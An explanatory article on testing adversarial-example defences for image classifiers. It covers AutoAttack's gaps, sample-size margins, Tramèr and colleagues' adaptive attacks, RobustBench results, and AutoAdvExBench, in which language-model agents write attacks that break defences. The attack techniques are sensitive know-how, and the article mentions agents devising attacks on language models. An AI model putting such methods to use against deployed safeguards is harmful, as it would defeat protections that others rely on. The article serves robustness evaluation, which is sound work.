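AutoAttack has a "rand" version for random defences, but it omits Square and uses only gradient-based attacks. Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square themselves. When the standard version detects randomness, it prints a warning that a user can easily miss.

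Averaging gradients works on random ensembles whose gradients are informative. Boytsov's group also built ensembles from three different architectures, with adversarial training and no front ends. PGD without averaging left accuracy at 64% to 67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 29% to 47%. AutoAttack can therefore handle randomness by averaging gradients and can handle gradient masking by querying the model, but it failed against a defence that combined randomness with masking.

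Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack's own tests covered four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's group examined, and it only partly broke two that the group broke completely. A builder who tunes a front end until it scores well against AutoAttack may be selecting for weaknesses that the suite misses.

### How many pictures a claim needs

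Testers often attack only a few hundred pictures to save time. If a fraction p of n randomly chosen pictures survives, the 99% interval is roughly

p ± 2.58 √(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 75% on 500 pictures has a margin of 5 points either way, so the accuracy on the full test set could plausibly be from 70% to 80%. The margin would be about 16 points with 50 pictures and 1.1 with 10,000. If the DRIFT tests used 189 pictures, as their percentages suggest, the reported 50.12% has a margin of more than 9 points.

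In the *RobustBench* tutorial by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, two of AutoAttack's four attacks left a network with 52% accuracy on the first 50 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The full suite leaves the same network with 59.53% in the standard evaluation. The test with fewer attacks gave the lower figure because its 50 pictures happened to be harder.

Comparing two defences on the same pictures makes better use of a small sample, because only the pictures on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, out of 500 attacked pictures, the first defence alone is right on 30 and the second alone on 10. The first is ahead by 20 pictures, or 4 percentage points, with a 99% margin of error of about 3.2 points. If each defence were tested on a separate sample of 500 and accuracy were around 75%, the margin on the difference would be about 7 points, too wide to detect a 4-point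 gain.

These intervals account only for the uncertainty from which images were tested. The front end that kept 75% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks also had a margin of error of 5 points, yet its accuracy under BPDA was zero. A larger sample would have narrowed that margin without revealing that the gradient attacks were failing.

### Designing an attack for one defence

For each of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and its code and wrote down reasons the original test might have failed. They then tried the simplest attack that addressed those reasons, because simple attacks are easier to debug. They added complexity only when that attack wasn't enough. In one defence's code, the PGD attack left out the sign of the gradient. The error showed in the attack's success rate, which was 8.5% with one loss function and 32% with another, when the two usually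 differ by a few points.

Tramèr's group needed almost no new technique to break the defence most similar to a fixed wavelet front end. That defence kept only the largest coefficients of a cosine transform, rebuilt the image and classified it. Its reported accuracy on MNIST digits was above 75% when an attacker could change any 55 pixels, although earlier work had found that changing 25 can alter the digit a person sees. The original evaluation used only adversarial images made for the classifier without the transform. Tramèr's group rewrote the transform so that software could differentiate it, then ran an existing attack on the whole system. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

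If plain gradient descent fails, the next step is to find the component that obstructs it. The defence with 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 combined many small networks. Its code applied exponentials and logarithms that cancelled mathematically but made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing these operations and using a better-behaved loss reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 8/255 from a claimed 57% to below 20%. Attacking towards each wrong class in turn, from five starting points, reduced it to below 5%.

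The attack's loss also has to measure progress towards a wrong label. One defence trained a detector for each class and chose the class with the highest detector score. Its designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, but the true class's score can rise as much, leaving the label unchanged. Tramèr's group instead maximised the gap between a chosen wrong class's score and the highest score among the other classes. This lowered accuracy under attack from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point, which is one reason they considered the remaining robustness genuine.

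Some losses are too jagged for ordinary gradients to guide an attack. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer, has this problem because a tiny change to the image can change which values are kept and make the loss jump. PGD found adversarial images mostly by chance. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 small random perturbations at each step smoothed out the jumps, and 100 such steps reduced the accuracy under attack of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. A front end that keeps only the largest wavelet coefficients has similar jumps, so it should be tested the same way.

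AutoAttack was much less effective on this kind of defence. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* still reported 18.50% robust accuracy for a k-Winners-Take-All network. That network had a different architecture, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in robustness.

An attack on a randomised defence needs to average over the randomness while computing the perturbation. One defence mixed each picture with other random pictures and averaged the resulting scores. Its designers tested it by averaging the perturbations from many separate attacks, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr's group differentiated through the whole mixing and averaging procedure and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

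### Can language models do this work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could replace people in designing adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench tests how well language models can now design such attacks. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and narrowed the list to 211 suitably varied ones. Most would not run even after a few hours of work. The final benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences rewritten as clean exercises for a self-study course.

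The model receives the defence's code, a working version of its classifier and 1,000 pictures, and it may also receive the paper. It has to return altered pictures within a perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. This is lenient towards the attacker, since a broken defence may still label 40% of pictures correctly. But the best adversarially trained networks keep well over half their clean accuracy under attack, so the model may be unable to break every defence if the collection includes networks like these.

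Early general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini's group then built an agent that runs the classifier, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never produced a differentiable version of the classifier, so these failures are weak evidence that the defences were strong. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks.

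The conference version by Carlini and colleagues, from July 2025, has the most recent scores, including those for Claude Opus 4 and an ensemble of agents. The public logs in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* go no further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the share of defences broken, in percent:

| Attacker | Exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
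| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

These scores are now old and probably well below what current models can do. In March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones, though they targeted language models, not image classifiers. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a builder can easily afford to run an agent against a new front end before publishing. A successful attack disproves the claimed robustness, but a failed one may only mean that the agent couldn't get the code to run.

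### The current yardstick

As of May 2026, the model collection of Croce and colleagues lists these results for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, in percent. The last row is a network with ordinary training:

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| Best WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16 | 67.73 |
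| Best 18-layer ResNet | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |

MeanSparse removes small variations from the network's internal features after training. Bunzel's survey reports 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for what is probably the same network, since its clean accuracy matches. RobustBench's figure is about two points lower, which a stronger attack may explain, because RobustBench reports the lowest accuracy under any known attack. In late 2020 the best figure was 65.87%, about eight points below today's.

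A builder should compare a front end with an adversarially trained network of similar size. For a ResNet-18 back end, the figure to compare against is 58.50%, because the top networks are far larger. The training data should also be similar, since many of the top networks used extra or generated images.

RobustBench accepts only defences that are deterministic, generally have non-zero gradients and do not run an optimisation loop for each prediction. A plain wavelet or scattering front end meets these conditions, but one that adds random noise does not. Rounding usually fails the gradient condition. Croce's group adopted the rules because defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The group also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks on the listed networks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its robustness figure may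 be too high.
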